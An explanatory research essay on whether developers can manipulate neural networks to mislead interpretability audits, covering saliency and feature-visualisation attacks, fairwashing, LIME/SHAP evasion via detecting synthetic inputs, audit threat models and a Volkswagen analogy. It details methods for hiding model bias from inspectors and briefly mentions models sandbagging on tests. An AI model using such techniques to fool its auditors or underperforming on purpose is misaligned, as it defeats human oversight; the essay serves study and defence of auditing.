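# Can a model developer deceive interpretability methods?

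## What does it mean for an interpretability method to be deceived?

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. This is difficult because of how these networks are made. A developer chooses the training data and procedure, and the procedure then sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody writes down what the numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people specify how models learn but not what the models learn.

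As Barez and colleagues point out, two networks can give the same outputs on every test but compute them differently, one relying on properties that carry over to new cases and the other on shortcuts that fail on those cases. An auditor, regulator or business customer (the inspector, from here on) therefore has a reason to look inside a network as well as test its outputs. Interpretability methods help by turning weights and internal activity into something a person can read, such as a heat map, a picture or a list of labelled features.

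A developer deceives an interpretability method by building or altering a network so that the method's output misleads its reader, while the network keeps working as before. Saying that the method is deceived is shorthand, because the method is a calculation and only its reader can hold a false belief.

### Layers, units and features

An image classifier such as Inception-V1, a 2015 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Each layer is made up of units. In the simplest case, a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero, written as $u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$. In some layers, a unit is a whole channel, which is the output of one small filter applied at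 every position in the image. A unit's output is called its activation.

Units in early layers tend to react to edges, and units in deeper layers to more complex patterns. In the last layer, each unit corresponds to one category. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) uses the example of a last-layer unit that responds to feathers, and we use the same example here.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of feathers. Many units respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in directions as well as in single units. A direction is a particular combination of activation across many units. Barez and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for what counts as a feature, requiring that its activation both predict that the concept is present and influence what the network does about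 that concept.

### What the methods are for

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input mattered for a particular output. For a photograph, every pixel gets a score, and the scores are usually drawn as a heat map called a saliency map. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, can score each field in tabular data, such as a loan application, by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. None of these scores describes what happens between the input and the output.

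Other methods take a piece of the network and ask what it detects. Two of them carry out the same search, for an input $x^*$ that makes the activation $f$ of a chosen unit as large as possible:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x)$$

The difference lies in $\mathcal{X}$, the set of images to search. If $\mathcal{X}$ is a collection of real photographs, the search returns the unit's top-activating images. If it is the space of all possible images, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step to maximise the activation, producing a feature visualisation. For the feather unit, an inspector would expect photographs of plumage from the first search and a synthetic, feathery texture from the second. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, note that both searches discard most of the information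 about how the unit behaves on other images, because they only take a maximum.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to address the problem of units that respond to many things. It rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature, which a person or a language model labels by looking at the inputs that activate it. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to identify the connected units or features that together carry out one computation. They test a proposed circuit by replacing the activity of its parts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

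### Faithful explanations and misleading ones

All these outputs can look convincing and be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes out reasons for each decision, trained on reasons written by people. These reasons may be very well written, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the system made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

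Faithfulness comes in degrees, and it needs a test that an explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) insists on this last condition, since a check that can never come out against an explanation supports nearly anything. One such test works by intervention. Barez and colleagues describe it as follows. Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour of interest, and let $S$ be some component that the explanation treats as important. The tester replaces the activity of $S$ with a reference value and records the drop:

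$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x)\ \text{with}\ S\ \text{replaced})$$

An explanation is faithful in this respect if its importance scores rise and fall with these measured drops over many inputs. An inspector could suppress the feather unit and see whether the classifier stops recognising feathers.

An explanation can fail such a test for three different reasons, and they call for different responses.

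An interpretability method can mislead because it is weak, even when no one has tampered with the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same maps. Maps that barely change when the weights are randomised cannot be explaining what the network learned. Feature visualisation can also mislead on ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared how the layers of an unmodified Inception-V1 respond to photographs of a category and to the feature visualisation for that category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so the network processed them about as differently from photographs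 of their own category as it does photographs of another category. Similarity rose in the last third. The visualisations may therefore reflect the network's end result correctly, but they misrepresent how it processes photographs, which is what an inspector may want to know.

A second possibility is that someone tampered with the input. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the standard case. A classifier labels a picture "dog", and a saliency map marks the regions behind that label. Someone then alters the picture imperceptibly, which changes the map drastically but leaves the label the same. Early versions of this attack needed access to the network's internals, but later versions did not. Neither kind changes the network, so the attack affects only the explanations of the altered pictures.

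The remaining possibility is that somebody changed the model. Baniecki and Biecek call this model manipulation and write it as a move from weights $\theta$ to weights $\theta'$. If $g$ is the explanation, then for every input $x$ in the data

$$g(f_\theta, x) \neq g(f_{\theta'}, x) \quad \text{while} \quad f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta'}(x).$$

The model's predictions stay nearly the same, but the explanations change. Attacks that begin in the training data can also have this effect, because the data shapes the model's weights during training.

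Deception by a developer means changing the model in order to mislead the interpretability method. Routine retraining also shifts explanations, but it doesn't count because it lacks that purpose. Tampering with a network is technically similar to tampering with an input image. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) remarks that both exploit the same property of neural networks: anyone with access can calculate how a small change to a pixel or a weight would alter the explanation. The difference matters more to an inspector, who can replace altered images with new ones. New images may not help if the developer has altered the network, because every explanation the inspector computes depends on that network.

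A method's weakness still makes deception possible, because a developer can mislead people only when what the method measures can differ from what the network does.

### Two ways to be unreliable

Geirhos and colleagues turn this slack into a definition. In words, a visualisation method is unreliable if somebody can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They then restate the definition as a formula. With $m(u)$ for the visualisation of unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ for two units that behave alike, it requires that there exist units $u$ and $v$ with

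$$m(u) = m(v) \quad \text{and} \quad u \not\sim v.$$

The sentence describes one behaviour with two pictures, but the formula describes two behaviours with the same picture. To match the sentence, the formula would have to read $m(u) \neq m(v)$ and $u \sim v$.

The difference between the sentence and the formula matters because a method can have either fault without the other. A method that returns the same grey square for every unit is perfectly reliable according to the sentence, because no developer can alter its output. But it is useless, since a harmful unit and a harmless one get the same square. (The saliency maps that stayed much the same when the weights were randomised come close to this.) A method that prints out every weight in the network satisfies the formula, because networks that behave differently never share a printout. But a developer can change the printout without changing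 the behaviour, for instance by doubling one unit's activation and halving the weights that carry it onward.

Both faults should worry an inspector. If a developer can change the explanation without changing the behaviour, they can hide evidence of a problem. Geirhos and colleagues mention a scenario that recurs in the literature, in which a developer learns that a model exploits a protected attribute such as gender. Removing the bias would reduce accuracy, so the developer has an incentive to hide it instead. A favourable explanation is also less useful as evidence if models that behave differently can produce it. An inspector who approves a network because of its pictures has in effect approved every other network that yields the same pictures, including any the inspector would have rejected. This can happen without manipulation, since two units may share their five or ten top-activating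 images and respond quite differently to everything else.

Both faults also occur in feature attribution. Baniecki and Biecek define model manipulation as changing the explanation while keeping the predictions the same. Their list of attacks also includes the reverse, called "full disguise". It relies on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger changes the prediction but not the explanation.

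The feather unit shows both faults. Geirhos and colleagues added a unit, A, to a classifier that contains the feather unit, F, and a unit that responds to donuts, D. A reacts to natural photographs just as F does, but its feature visualisation is D's donut picture. A therefore behaves like F but has a different picture, and it has the same picture as D but behaves differently. Both faults occur whenever a developer can give one unit another unit's genuine visualisation. This is also the most useful sort of disguise, because an inspector might be suspicious of a unit whose visualisation was plain noise, but would not be suspicious of a donut in a classifier that does recognise donuts.

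The definition requires behaviour to stay the same only on "relevant test data". A and F agree on natural photographs but differ on the synthetic images that the visualisation program generates as it turns noise into a finished picture. No user submits such images and no ordinary accuracy test includes them, so a developer can choose the model's output on them freely. An inspector therefore has to ask which inputs are covered by a claim that a model's behaviour stays the same.

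Geirhos and colleagues offer their altered network as a proof of concept and say they do not know whether a developer will ever try to deceive an auditor this way. Nanfack and colleagues treat the prospect as more pressing. They ask whether a malicious actor could modify a network to hide what it really does from an interpretability method. They assume that whoever creates a model can alter it before the inspector receives it, and they expect the worry to grow as networks gain capacity.

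## Who would hide what a model does, and what could they control?

Research on explaining models often assumes that everyone involved wants the explanation to be right. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such settings cooperative in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Examples include an engineer debugging a network and a company developing a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things. In Bordt and colleagues' example, a bank refuses someone a loan. The customer wants to know whether the bank discriminated, and the bank knows that the customer may use its explanation to contest the decision.

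An audit is adversarial in this sense whenever the developer has something to lose. Most developers may be honest, but an inspector who wants to rule out cheating needs to know how a developer could cheat. That depends largely on who controls each part of the inspection.

### The developer, the outsider and the model itself

An outside attacker, who might doctor the images a model receives or slip bad examples into its training data, works against both the developer and the inspector. The developer wants to catch the attacker and can give the inspector old versions of the model, training records and anything else that might help. But a developer who is concealing something controls all of this material and has a reason to withhold it.

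A model may also behave in ways that hide its abilities without anyone intending it. The best-known worry is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. Here, too, the developer may know no more than the inspector. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats sandbagging separately from deception by a company. It proposes four levels of audit for companies that build the most capable AI systems. From the second level up, auditors investigate sandbagging with some access to the model's internals, but second-level auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the third and fourth levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception.

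### What each side controls

In security research, a threat model describes what an adversary wants, knows and can do. Here the adversary is the developer, who can always alter the model before the inspector sees it. The other assumptions vary, and each can favour the developer or the inspector.

| Choice | Favours the developer | Favours the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Model examined | The developer hands over a specially prepared copy | The inspector checks that the copy matches the model in use |
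| Method and settings | The developer picks them, or knows them in advance | The inspector picks them and keeps them private |
| Random starting point (seed) | The developer can rerun the method and submit the best result | The inspector sets it, so a disguise has to work from any start |
| Data | The developer picks the examples, or has labels that the inspector lacks | The inspector collects and labels examples independently |
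| Reference model | Only the developer has the unaltered version | The inspector gets earlier versions and training records |
| Access | The inspector can only send queries (black-box) | The inspector can read the weights and internal activity (white-box) |
| Notice | The developer can recognise the audit | The developer cannot tell the audit from ordinary use |

A developer who picks the explanation method may be able to hide what a model does without tampering with it. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model, and the methods disagreed about which facts about the person had mattered most. They also found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German dataset of credit applicants. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. A bank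 that can choose among these explanations can give the customer whichever is hardest to contest. SHAP allows another choice, because someone has to select the reference population it compares the person with.

An inspector can take these choices away from the developer, but the developer can still prepare if they know what the inspector will look for. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove a version of this for fairness audits in which the auditor can only send queries. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that would pass the fairness test. Let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be the set of models that the auditor would find believable, given what they know about the task. The auditor accepts answers that could have come from a model in both sets, and the proof assumes that at least one such model exists. A company that knows $\mathcal{H}_a$ can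 then always answer the audit using some model

$$h_m \in \mathcal{H}_a \cap \mathcal{F},$$

whatever model it gives its real users. The proof takes only a few lines, but it has an awkward consequence for auditors. If they use a public dataset to decide which answers are believable, the company can use it too. The theorem is about answers to queries, though a developer who knows which heat maps or pictures an inspector considers normal seems to have much the same advantage.

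Companies often know when an audit is happening. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues state that current regulatory practice requires auditors to give notice, and Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe regulatory audits as typically declared or easy to detect. They also calculate how little cheating a company would need. Suppose an auditor compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. Let $d$ be the difference between the two rates, $\varepsilon$ the largest difference the auditor allows, and $n_{\min}$ the number of queries about the smaller group. To pass, the company must change at least

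$$m \geq \lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

answers. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a company that exceeds the limit by one percentage point has to change only two answers. This is why some researchers want to hide audit queries among others.

An inspector who has the weights can avoid this trick by running the model themselves, but they still need to know that the deployed model uses the same weights. At Brundage and colleagues' second level, auditors would check this by developing statistical signatures to compare the audited model with the deployed one.

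The first audit level that Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026 consists mainly of a few weeks of querying the model, with limited internal information. They call this the peak of current practice, but say it cannot detect intentional concealment because the auditors largely take the company's word. The fourth level is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to cheat, using several independent audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. They judged that this level "appears infeasible today". Cost is another obstacle. They loosely estimate \$300,000 to \$600,000 for a first-level audit and several million dollars a year for either of the top two levels.

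### Three published scenarios

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a network that predicts people's incomes. A regulator wants to know whether it is accurate and whether it relies on race. The regulator can check accuracy with fresh data, but uses an explanation method to check for reliance on race. A "lazy developer" who has already found that the model is biased alters it so that the bias no longer appears in the explanation, instead of fixing it. Heo and colleagues argue that the regulator then has no way to detect the bias, because the owner typically keeps the original model and the training data private.

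This seems too strong for their own example. The income data they use includes race and sex as inputs, so a regulator could change only the race field and see whether the prediction changes. If the altered model still relies on race, this test can reveal it whatever the explanation looks like. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that explanations are often redundant in such cases and that examiners would do better to test the decisions directly. The lazy developer's real gain from hiding the original model is that the regulator can't show that the explanation has changed.

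Nanfack and colleagues describe a regulator for whom direct testing is harder. The developer is willing to deploy a biased model but has to give the regulator access to it. The regulator looks at the top-activating images of various units and might notice that a unit responds mostly to people of one gender. But it cannot easily measure the bias, because it has no labels for the gender, race or age of the people in the images. The developer has these labels and uses them to alter the model so that the top-activating images look more balanced while the model's decisions stay unfair.

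This advantage could be temporary, since a regulator who suspects a particular bias can pay people to label some images. It lasts longer if the regulator doesn't know which bias to look for. Nanfack and colleagues suggest such a case, in which the regulator might be looking for a bias that nobody has categorised before.

In Geirhos and colleagues' scenario, a startup wants to hide something about its model from a third-party auditor who uses feature visualisation. The startup can change the network however it likes, including by adding units, whereas the developers in the other two scenarios only adjust the weights of an existing network. The startup cannot control the visualisation method, its settings or the random image from which it starts, so the disguise has to work when the auditor runs the method independently. The auditor could also find the added units, because they are part of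 the network it receives. Bordt and colleagues think that code review could in principle expose some explicit attacks of this kind. They are less hopeful about exposing a developer who picks, from many ordinary models of similar accuracy, one that happens to give convenient explanations.

Geirhos and colleagues write that the startup scenario "may rarely be plausible" and that in most cases they don't expect anyone to manipulate a network. They consider it anyway, partly because other researchers have proposed feature visualisation as an auditing tool. Heo and colleagues are more worried, and expect the incentive to cheat to grow as more companies use complex neural networks.

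None of these papers has evidence about what real developers intend. The car industry provides much better evidence that a large company will build a product to mislead a regulator.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

In a January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had written software to cheat on the US emissions test. They did so after their supervisors realised in 2006 that the diesel engine they were designing for the American market could not meet the stricter nitrogen oxide limits due in 2007 and still attract enough customers.

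They could do this because regulators tested cars on a stationary rig, using published driving cycles. When the software detected one of these cycles, the car kept its emissions within the limits. On the road, the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standards allowed. Some engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told the people at the meeting, in effect, not to get caught.

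In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising tests by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a test rig. Volkswagen installed the new function in existing cars during maintenance, and employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the vehicles. A notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists vehicle speed, engine running time and barometric pressure among the other inputs the software used.

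The scheme failed after a 2014 study by West Virginia University compared emissions on the road with emissions on the rig. Two of the three vehicles tested on the road, both Volkswagen models, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain, and for more than a year its employees gave false reasons, such as driving patterns and technical problems. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian regulators that some cars controlled emissions differently on the rig and on the road. About two weeks later, Volkswagen admitted to the cheating software, which was in about 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States.

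Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, and the court accepted a \$2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. In September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for software that cheats emissions tests to its compliance checks, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

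Volkswagen's motive was much like that of Heo and colleagues' lazy developer, who would have found it harder to meet the standard than to appear to meet it. The software is closer to Geirhos and colleagues' network, which contains a unit trained to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images used in feature visualisation. In both cases the designer knew the inspection method well enough to build something that detected its use.

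The analogy fails in some important ways. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the test and on the road, so researchers could expose the problem by taking the same measurements there. The lazy developer's model makes nearly the same predictions in the audit as in use, and only the explanation is misleading, so testing the model on more ordinary cases won't reveal a difference. An auditor could give Geirhos and colleagues' network something like a road test by checking which photographs activate the disguised unit, and could find feathers where the visualisation shows a donut.

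Regulators also had a legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and emissions of 40 times that limit are hard to explain away. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations have no equivalent standard, because complicated models generally have no single correct explanation to compare with. If two methods disagree, the developer can say that they measure different things, which may well be true.

Volkswagen also needed many people to keep quiet. Engineers raised objections more than once, an employee eventually told regulators, and about 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents as the truth came out. Altering a neural network could take far fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

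### Has a developer ever done this?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer falsifying an interpretability result to deceive an inspector. Heo, Nanfack, Geirhos and their colleagues altered networks themselves to find out whether interpretability results could be falsified.

This is only weak evidence that developers are honest. A successful disguise would not become public, and developers have probably had few occasions to try one. If Brundage and colleagues are right that the most thorough audits in early 2026 relied mainly on queries, few outside auditors were examining models' internals closely enough to make a disguise worthwhile. In their scheme, comprehensive interpretability research begins only at the third level.

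Other kinds of outside scrutiny have had problems. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that scientists found inconsistencies in data Meta had shared with them for research. They also cite a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that was criticized because the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. Neither example shows that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

Godinot and colleagues describe a case from a 2025 Reuters report that looks more deliberate. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam ads. According to the report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. Godinot and colleagues say this helped Meta avoid a regulatory crackdown without paying for systematic checks on its advertisers. Meta had the advantage of knowing what the regulators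 would look at, though the case involved no interpretability method.

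## Can a developer change which inputs a model appears to use?

A developer can change which inputs a model appears to use, sometimes without changing any of its decisions. Feature attribution methods compare a model's output on one input with its output on altered versions of that input, many of which never occur in practice. A developer can change the model's output on those versions without ordinary users noticing.

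### What the scores measure

Gradient saliency gives each input number the slope of the output in that direction:

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)$$

The slope depends on $x$ and its closest neighbours, which each differ from $x$ by a small change to one number. Real photographs almost never differ in only one pixel, so the model will never receive most of these neighbours.

LIME tests the model on inputs that differ more from the real case. It makes many synthetic versions of the case by adding random noise to the fields, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the fields to those outputs. Each field's weight is its score. SHAP also fits a weighted sum, but it makes its synthetic versions by keeping some of the person's fields and replacing the rest with values from a reference population. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output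 for this person and its average output for the reference population.

Both methods look for the explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} \left[f(x') - g(x')\right]^2 \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g),$$

where $\pi_x(x')$ says how much each synthetic version counts and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. The model $f$ enters this formula only through its outputs at the synthetic points $x'$.

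These points can be strange. A synthetic loan application might describe a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) plotted real records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida, alongside the synthetic versions LIME generates from them. Even with all the fields compressed into two dimensions, the synthetic records were spread out very differently from the real ones.

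### Two inputs that always agree

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a lender's data contain a protected attribute $x_1$ and a neutral one $x_2$, and the two are equal for every applicant. (Real attributes rarely match this well.) The developer can choose any number $k$ and use the model

$$f_k(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + k(x_2 - x_1).$$

For real applicants the bracket is always zero, so $k$ has no effect on their scores. For example, the applicant $(3,3)$ scores 3 for every value of $k$. But the gradient is $(1-k,\ k)$, so the developer can set either component to any value by choosing $k$.

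| $k$ | The model simplifies to | Score for (3,3) | Gradient | Score for (3,5), who doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | $x_2$ | 3 | (0, 1) | 5 |
| ½ | the average of the two | 3 | (½, ½) | 4 |
| −4 | $5x_1 - 4x_2$ | 3 | (5, −4) | −5 |

An inspector who reads the gradient would blame $x_1$ if $k = 0$ and $x_2$ if $k = 1$.

LIME and SHAP have the same problem here. With a single applicant $(1,1)$ as the reference population, SHAP needs the model's outputs for the mixed cases $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ to divide the credit between the two inputs. No real applicant has these values, and the model's outputs for them are $3-2k$ and $1+2k$. The resulting SHAP scores are $2(1-k)$ for $x_1$ and $2k$ for $x_2$. They correctly add up to 2, the difference between the two real applicants' scores, but the developer determines the split by choosing $k$. LIME fits a weighted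 sum to the model, which is already a weighted sum, so it recovers the weights $1-k$ and $k$, apart from the effect of its penalty for complexity.

The report for $k = 1$ is correct as a description of the function. The model computes $x_2$, and changing $x_1$ alone does not affect the score. The intervention test that Barez and colleagues describe would confirm the explanation, so it is faithful by that standard.

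It is still a bad answer to the inspector's question, which was presumably whether people with different values of the protected attribute get different scores. They do, and a developer who moves $k$ from 0 to 1 completely changes the explanation without changing any applicant's score. If the inspector concludes that the protected attribute no longer affects who gets a loan, they are wrong, even though the explanation is true.

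The report still has some value, because the two models would give different outputs if the attributes ever diverged. An inspector who expects different applicants next year therefore has a reason to care which model the lender uses. But no one can tell from the present data whether the developer chose $k$ to prepare for those applicants or to get past the inspector.

The example also shows a limit of the test suggested earlier for Heo and colleagues' lazy developer, which was to change only the race field and see whether the prediction changes. Changing $x_1$ alone turns $(3,3)$ into $(4,3)$, another applicant who doesn't exist, and the model with $k = 1$ passes because its prediction stays the same. The test is more informative when the changed record could belong to a real person. An inspector can avoid the problem by comparing the scores of actual applicants, which don't depend on $k$.

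### The general case

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that the same thing can happen with far more complicated data. They assume that real inputs lie on a surface with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a photograph may consist of thousands of numbers, but photographs vary in far fewer independent ways because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Training determines how the model behaves along the surface, but not in the directions that lead off it, which are most of the directions that a gradient measures.

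Let $D$ be the number of input values and $d$ the dimension of the surface $S$. Take any classifier $g$ whose slopes are bounded, and any explanation $h^t$ that somebody would like it to have. Anders and colleagues show that another classifier $\tilde g$ exists which gives exactly the same outputs as $g$ everywhere on $S$, and whose gradient explanation satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_{\tilde g,i}(x) - h^t_i(x)\right)^2 \leq \frac{d}{D}$$

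for every $x$ on the surface, once the explanations have a suitable scale. The proof sets the slopes in the $D-d$ directions off the surface to whatever the target requires, so they contribute no error. Only the $d$ directions along the surface can go wrong, and each adds at most $1/D$. If images made of 3,000 numbers varied in just 30 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.01.

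The lender's data have $D = 2$ and $d = 1$, since all applicants lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Moving up this line raises both attributes together and raises the score at the same rate for every $k$, so the two parts of the gradient always add up to 1. The developer can change only how the score varies in the direction perpendicular to the line.

Anders and colleagues describe another lending example, in which a bank's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid, always 40% of income here, as an input and gives income and tax large weights that cancel out. Nobody's result changes, but the explanation now makes the model appear to use mostly financial information. This trick is cruder than the one with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Gender still has a weight of 0.9 in the gradient, but that looks small next to about 400 for income and −1,000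 for tax. An inspector who knew the tax rate could work out that the two large weights cancel.

Given the theorem, one possible repair is to discard the part of an explanation that points off the surface. In the example with two attributes, this turns $(1-k,\ k)$ into $(½, ½)$ for every $k$. The developer can no longer affect the result, but the inspector also no longer learns whether the model uses $x_1$ or $x_2$. That seems right to me, because the applicants' scores aren't enough to determine which one it uses either.

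In practice, the inspector has to estimate the surface from data. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this took Anders and colleagues about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expected larger photographs to be a serious challenge. They also tried to manipulate the repaired explanations directly and found it considerably harder, though they don't claim it is impossible.

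### Substitute explanations

The experiments came before the theory. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named the problem and defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". In the paper's scenario, the developer leaves the biased model unchanged and instead shows the inspector a simpler model, presented as an explanation of how the real one works.

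The substitutes were rule lists, short series of if–then rules that a person can read from top to bottom. Aïvodji and colleagues trained biased models on two datasets, one to predict whether Americans earned more than \$50,000 and the other whether offenders in Florida would reoffend. They then searched for rule lists that agreed with each model's decisions but looked fairer. They measured unfairness by the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, as in the fairness audits described earlier.

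On the income data, the model had a gap of 0.13 among the people who wanted an explanation. The best rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions. On the reoffending data, the model had a gap of 0.17 and the rule list had a gap of 0.080, but the rule list agreed with only 74.8% of the model's decisions.

The gap depends only on predictions, so a rule list can look fairer than the model only if it disagrees with the model about some people. An inspector who has the actual decisions can calculate the model's gap and ignore the rule list. The danger is greater for someone who sees only their own decision. For each of 2,634 rejected women in the income data, Aïvodji and colleagues also found a rule list that gave the same decision and showed no gap among similar people. This is less surprising than it sounds, because each list had to match the model on just one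 person.

The 2019 rule lists fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were made for, which might have helped an inspector detect the lists. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that substitute explanations can also justify later decisions about other people, and that a substitute can carry over from one model to another. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

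### Altered image classifiers

Heo and colleagues adjusted the weights of three standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make their saliency maps misleading while keeping the predicted labels mostly correct. They mainly targeted Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back from the output towards the pixels.

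Some of the alterations made the maps uninformative, for example by highlighting the frame of the picture regardless of where the object was. Heo and colleagues tested these alterations on 10,000 photographs the networks had not been trained on. Alterations aimed at Grad-CAM succeeded on between 67% and 99.9% of the photographs, depending on the network and the type of alteration. For LRP, the range was 27% to 99.9%. Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds for success themselves, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

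They also tried to make the maps highlight the wrong object by swapping the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine in test images built to contain both. With LRP, this worked on about 95% of 200 images for a network called VGG19, but on none for DenseNet121. A developer may therefore find it harder to produce a specific false explanation than to hide the true one.

The networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, counting only the top-ranked label. A regulator who never saw the original network would probably not notice the loss. Some alterations also affected methods that Heo and colleagues had not targeted, although alterations aimed at Grad-CAM usually had little effect on LRP.

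The researchers tested whether they had changed the explanation or what the network looks at. They erased parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map. If the map is good, the network's prediction should collapse quickly. The original maps worked about equally well on the original and altered versions of DenseNet121, which suggests that both versions relied on much the same regions. Erasing parts in the order given by the altered maps weakened the prediction more slowly than erasing them at random.

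So these maps were wrong in a way that the report for $k = 1$ is not, because the altered maps fail an intervention test and that report passes one. The failure also weakens Heo and colleagues' claim that detecting the manipulation would not be simple, since a regulator could compare a map with random erasure using only the altered network. But they ran this check on only one combination of network and alteration, and other combinations might do better.

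Heo and colleagues found that one method, SmoothGrad, was much harder to fool. It averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, so a developer has to control the gradients for all the images close to the original. Producing a convincing false map lowered the network's accuracy by around 10%, even when a label counted as correct if it was among the network's first five choices. A regulator who tests accuracy would have a good chance of noticing the drop.

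Anders and colleagues, citing Heo's work as their inspiration, altered image classifiers so that the saliency maps showed the number 42, whatever was in the picture. The maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the intended 42, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single altered model could produce misleading maps under three different gradient-based methods. The images were small, at most the size of those in CIFAR10, but the result fits the theorem well, since the developer could choose almost any picture as the explanation.

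### A model that recognises synthetic records

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, which makes them attractive to an inspector with black-box access. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can detect the synthetic records these methods use, because they look different from real ones, and treat them differently. Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness in emissions tests, with cars that detected the tests and changed how they ran.

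Slack and colleagues began with models that were as biased as possible. On COMPAS, the model predicted that every African-American defendant was at high risk of reoffending and that nobody else was. A similar rule used the proportion of white residents to predict violent crime in American communities, and another used gender to judge German credit applicants. They then combined each biased rule with a harmless one based on an irrelevant field. The combined model used the biased rule for records that looked real and the harmless rule for records that looked synthetic.

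The table gives the results on held-out cases when the harmless rule used a single field. A disguise succeeded if the harmless field replaced the protected attribute at the top of the explanation. The last column shows how often the model disguised against SHAP still made the same decision as the biased rule.

| Dataset | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Decisions preserved under the SHAP disguise |
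|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

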